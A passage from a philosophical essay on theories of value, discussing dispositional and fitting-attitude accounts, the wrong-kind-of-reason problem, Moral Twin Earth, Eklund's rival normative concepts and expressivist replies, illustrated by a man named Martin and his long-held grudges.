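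The theory seems weakest in its account of criticism. Suppose the cellist establishes that she would value the quartet under ideal conditions. She might still say "So what?", because she wanted to know whether the quartet deserved her devotion and has instead learned something about herself. Svavarsdóttir distinguishes two purposes she might have had in asking. She may just want the correct answer, in which case an oracle could save her a lot of trouble. Or she may want to do the thinking and feeling herself, in which case the oracle would be as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer when she has just started a thriller. Svavarsdóttir suggests that dispositional theorists should adopt the second interpretation, on which criticism is valuable as an exercise and not as a way to learn about one's dispositions.

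This is plausible for the cellist, who has to live with her decision, but less so for a trustee choosing between two charities. The trustee would gladly consult an oracle, because the people the charity helps gain nothing from her exercising her emotions. Even Martin might benefit from being told that he would drop his grudges if he looked at them properly, since he would then have a reason to look.

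There is less circularity here than in the newspaper example. Martin's attachment to page 12 comes from an afternoon in 2003 and has hardly changed since. If he now recalls what the man actually said, and that he had just lost his job, Martin may respond differently. A response based on a clearer view can correct an earlier one, as a second look in better light can correct a first impression of colour. This explains how one response can improve on another, but not why the best available response should be right about what has value.

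### The demon who demands admiration

According to the fitting-attitude view, something is valuable if and only if it merits being valued. Franz Brentano defended an early version in 1889, on which the good is what it is correct to love. On this view, Martin's grudges are valuable only if they merit his devotion, no matter how devoted he is. The view also explains how something can be valuable before anyone values it. The undiscovered fungus that would cure a disease merits a favourable attitude now, though nobody has that attitude yet.

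The view must explain what it is for something to merit an attitude, and many of its defenders say it is for there to be sufficient reason to have that attitude. This answer faces what philosophers call the wrong kind of reason problem. Suppose a demon will torture everyone on earth unless we admire him. We then have an excellent reason to admire him, but the threat doesn't make him admirable. In Roger Crisp's version, a demon will hurt you unless you prefer a saucer of mud, like the one Anscombe's man wanted. You then have good reason to prefer the saucer, but the threat doesn't make the mud any better.

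Counting only reasons that come from the thing itself, and not from the benefits of having the attitude, does not clearly exclude the demon's threat. The demon's readiness to torture people who don't admire him is a fact about him, and it is hard to state the restriction so that it excludes this fact but keeps, say, a doctor's readiness to risk her life for strangers.

A more promising reply is that the threat is a reason to want to admire the demon, and to take steps that might bring this about, such as hiring a hypnotist, but not a reason to admire him. People don't seem able to admire somebody simply because doing so would be beneficial, just as nobody can believe that the moon is hollow because a millionaire has offered a prize for believing it. Critics object that this seems to deny the obvious, since if anything could justify admiring the demon, preventing the torture of everyone on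 earth could. Both sides can agree that people should come to admire him if they can, but they differ over whether the threat is a reason to admire him or a reason to do something that produces admiration.

The other option is to stop explaining merit by reasons and treat fittingness as basic. Fear fits what is dangerous and amusement fits what is funny, whatever other reasons there are for or against feeling them. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson point out that a cruel joke may be very funny even though it would be wrong to laugh. Similarly, Martin's sister sometimes tells him that his grudges are bad for his blood pressure, which is a reason to give them up, but the insults may still deserve resentment. She is talking about fit when she says that a remark about a car was never worth thirty years of resentment.

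Taking fittingness as basic makes the account less informative, because it is difficult to say much more than that admiration fits the admirable without circularity. The account still implies that value depends on which responses a thing deserves, and that the demon's threats are irrelevant to it. But like Johnston's alternative, it explains value using a normative notion, and the four conditions contain none. They describe what Martin's state does, and the state would do the same things if it fitted nothing.

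### Moral Twin Earth

Perhaps the role instead determines what the word "good" refers to. A concept's normative role is the part it plays in motivation, deliberation and criticism. Eklund is inclined to think that playing such a role makes a concept normative. He imagines Martians who notice humans using the word "right" and introduce their own word, "thgir", for whatever property "right" stands for. They never recommend anything by calling it thgir, and take only a clinical interest in which acts are thgir. "Thgir" and "right" stand for the same property, but only "right" has a normative role. One property can therefore have both a normative and a non-normative name. It is more controversial whether two words can share a normative role but stand for different properties.

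Some naturalists are committed to saying that they can. The Cornell realists, including Richard Boyd and David Brink, think that moral words, much like "water", refer to whatever causally regulates their use. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the stuff in its lakes and taps has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. When its inhabitants say "water", they are talking about XYZ. A visitor from Earth who learned this would conclude that they were using the word for something else, and that he and they had nothing to argue about.

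In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons constructed a moral version of the Twin Earth thought experiment. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" to evaluate each other's conduct, and they normally do what they judge to be right. But suppose the properties described by a duty-based theory regulate their use of these words, while the properties described by a consequence-based theory regulate ours. Horgan and Timmons attribute the difference to the Twin Earthlings' temperament, which is more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy than ours. If the causal theory is true, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets. When a Twin Earthling says it isn't right to lie to save five people and an Earthling says it is, they are like two people talking about XYZ and H2O, and both may be correct. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong, because the two would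 take themselves to disagree about what to do, and we would agree that they do.

The argument doesn't depend on causation. Eklund notes that it also applies to theories like Jackson's, on which moral words refer to whatever best fits a community's platitudes about morality. Communities can have different platitudes. *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth* (Holland 2001) applies the argument to dispositional theories. It raises a difficulty for Lewis. If "we" are the speaker and people like her, and Twin Earthlings would value different things under ideal conditions, then their word "value" and ours apply to different things.

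Naturalists have several replies. Janice Dowell doubts that our reactions to the story are evidence of anything, because competent speakers of English have no special knowledge of what words mean in an imaginary language. This seems to dismiss our reactions too quickly, since we can often tell whether a foreign word is a good translation of ours by seeing how people use it. Others accept that people on the two planets refer to different things but say that these people still disagree. Two sports fans who know all the same facts about a racehorse may argue about whether it is an athlete because they use "athlete" differently. They are disagreeing about how to use the word, which may matter if there is a prize for the athlete of the year. The Earthlings and Twin Earthlings could similarly be arguing about which concept should govern their decisions. That would explain the argument, but it leaves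 open what would make either side right.

A further reply is that some properties attract reference more strongly than others. Being green is a more natural property than being "grue". Something is grue if it is green and observed before 2100, or blue and not observed before then. People who say "green" therefore mean green, although everything they have called green so far is also grue. If one moral property were similarly privileged, speakers on both planets might refer to it despite their different habits. Eklund thinks this could help with Moral Twin Earth. But the privileged properties are those that mark objective similarities and explain things, and a property could be good at explaining things without being a better guide to action.

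### Whether another community could have a rival concept

Eklund's 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts* starts from the same possibility but asks a different question. In *Reply to Critics*, Eklund summarises it with a community he calls the Others, who have a word that guides their choices exactly as "right" guides ours but applies to different acts. The question is who has the better concept. We can say that ours is the right one to use, the Others can say that theirs is the "right" one in their sense, and both claims may be true.

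Some philosophers will be content to leave it there. Eklund is concerned with what he calls the ardent realist, who thinks that reality itself favours certain ways of acting. It isn't enough for her that some facts about what is right don't depend on anyone's opinion, because there are also such facts about what is "right" in the Others' sense. She wants to know which of the two reality favours, but she has trouble asking, because using her own normative words takes the answer for granted and using only descriptive words changes the subject. Eklund thinks she must either give up the question or say that it is inexpressible, and neither choice is appealing.

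One response is to deny that the Others are possible. On this view, two words with the same normative role must also have the same reference, so a community whose word guides action exactly as "right" does is talking about what is right, however strange its opinions are. Eklund calls this thesis referential normativity and argues that the ardent realist needs it, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

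The role of "and" in inference arguably fixes its meaning. Someone who uses the word infers "P and Q" from P together with Q, and infers each of P and Q from "P and Q". Ralph Wedgwood has proposed something similar for "ought". On his view, judging that one ought to do something commits one to planning to do it, so "ought" refers to whatever makes such plans correct. If this works, the role determines the reference, but only with the help of a standard of correctness for plans, which a purely psychological description of the role doesn't include. The proposal therefore doesn't help a naturalist who hopes to get from the role to value without any normative assumptions.

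Schroeter and Schroeter (2021), in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, argue that the thesis is false. They understand its appeal. It would guarantee that human beings and a race of intelligent spiders could directly disagree about what is right, however different their opinions, as long as they had words with the same role. But they think the normative role, which consists of a judgement's effects on motivation, emotion and action, is not enough to determine one specific property that settles, for every possible act, whether the act is right.

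Schroeter and Schroeter approach the problem by asking what we assign meanings for. One purpose is to explain how people reason. As Britain's prime minister, Theresa May might have thought in 2017 that she would have failed if she didn't deliver Brexit, noticed in 2019 that she hadn't, and concluded that she had failed. Her reasoning is valid only if "Brexit" means the same in both years, and we can explain it only if the meaning we assign reflects how she understood the word. Another purpose is to assess whether what people say is true, which requires a meaning that allows them to be mistaken. They argue that the normative role by itself doesn't justify assigning any particular property to "right" for these purposes. It doesn't even show that the word stands for a property that anything has, since both Mackie and someone who thinks that "right" merely expresses an attitude can accept the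 same role.

The comparison with "and" seems to support them. The rules for "and" cover both when we may assert "P and Q" and what we may infer from it. The normative role of "right" mostly concerns what happens after someone judges an act to be right, and does very little to determine which acts she should judge to be right. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, observes that normative concepts also play a role before a judgement is made, since people care about getting the answer right and treat evidence as relevant to it. This makes the role richer, but both Ruth and Martin may care about getting the answer right, and the role still doesn't determine what their evidence should be.

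McPherson thinks the ardent realist doesn't need referential normativity anyway. He calls the problem of the Others an "alarming symmetry", because for every criticism we make of them, they can make a matching one of us. He agrees that the symmetry can't arise if the Others are impossible, but denies that this would show that reality favours anything. A word could follow the rules for "and" until a certain date and the rules for "or" afterwards. Its role may allow it only one meaning, so that it has no rivals with the same role, yet nobody thinks reality favours using it. Eklund accepts that ruling out rivals isn't enough. If he makes up a song and is the only person who has ever sung it, his performance is trivially the best so far, even if he sings it badly.

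In place of referential normativity, McPherson appeals to authoritative normativity. The standards set by chess and etiquette can conflict without any problem, as when a player must choose between making a winning move and sparing her opponent's feelings. What she ought to do, all things considered, is supposed to settle the matter, and it makes no sense for two standards with that authority to conflict. According to McPherson, reality favours an act if the act has a positive property with this authority, no competing act has one, and nothing with the same authority counts against it. The Others may reply that their acts have a property that is authoritative* (authoritative in their sense), and ask why ours matters more. McPherson answers that to matter is to have an authoritative property. Anyone who insists that the symmetry remains is therefore just denying that there are any authoritative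 properties, which is the familiar view that nothing really matters.

McPherson is right that the ardent realist can say this, and that it would be odd to demand that she explain mattering in terms of something else. But his answer doesn't remove Eklund's difficulty, because the Others can say the same about what matters*. Eklund thinks attempts to break the symmetry this way are pretty hopeless, since they have to use normative words and the Others have matching ones. McPherson and Eklund also agree on a point that bears on Martin. Even if every community's word "good" had to refer to the same property, that would be a fact about words, and it is hard to see how it could explain why anything with the property deserves to guide what people do.

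### The expressivist response

Expressivists think it is a mistake to look for a property that "good" refers to. On their view, someone who calls a thing good is expressing a favourable attitude towards it, not describing it. R. M. Hare used a forerunner of Moral Twin Earth to support a similar view in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands among cannibals with a grammar book that translates one of their words as "good". He finds that they apply it to bold, burly people who collect more scalps than average, whereas he applies "good" to meek and gentle people. He doesn't conclude that the book is wrong. Both sides use their word to commend people, and they disagree about which people to commend.

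This explains Moral Twin Earth simply. The two planets' words mean the same because they have the same role, and there is no further question of whether they refer to the same property. Their speakers disagree in attitude. In Stevenson's example, one person wants to go to the cinema and the other to a concert, and they disagree about what to do that evening even if each has described their own wishes accurately.

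The response faces a well-known objection. Someone who says "If grudges are good, parents should teach their children to keep them" isn't expressing approval of grudges. But "good" must mean the same there as it does in "Grudges are good", or we couldn't conclude from the two sentences that parents should teach their children to keep grudges. Peter Geach pressed this objection in the 1960s, and expressivists have been trying to answer it ever since. Many of them now accept that "good" refers to goodness and that some things really are good, but only in a sense that adds nothing to calling those things good.

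Expressivists don't have to say that valuing a thing makes it valuable, although critics often accuse them of saying so. Blackburn treats that claim as one more evaluation, which we can accept or reject. On this view, kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them, not because people disapprove of it. Anyone who thought it would be fine if people stopped disapproving would have a nasty attitude towards dogs. The same reply applies to Lewis's worry about seasickness and petty sleaze, since we can consider a world where everyone admires sleaze and still disapprove of the sleaze there.

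So if Martin argues that his grudges are valuable because he values them so steadily, an expressivist will say that he is expressing approval of whatever he happens to care about, not reporting a consequence of the four conditions. His sister can decline to share that approval. An ardent realist will complain that Martin and his sister then have opposing attitudes, and nothing beyond those attitudes determines who is right. The expressivist can still say that Martin is wrong and give all his sister's reasons, including that most of the remarks were thoughtless and that two of the people in the notebook are dead. The expressivist doesn't think any further fact is needed to make him wrong.
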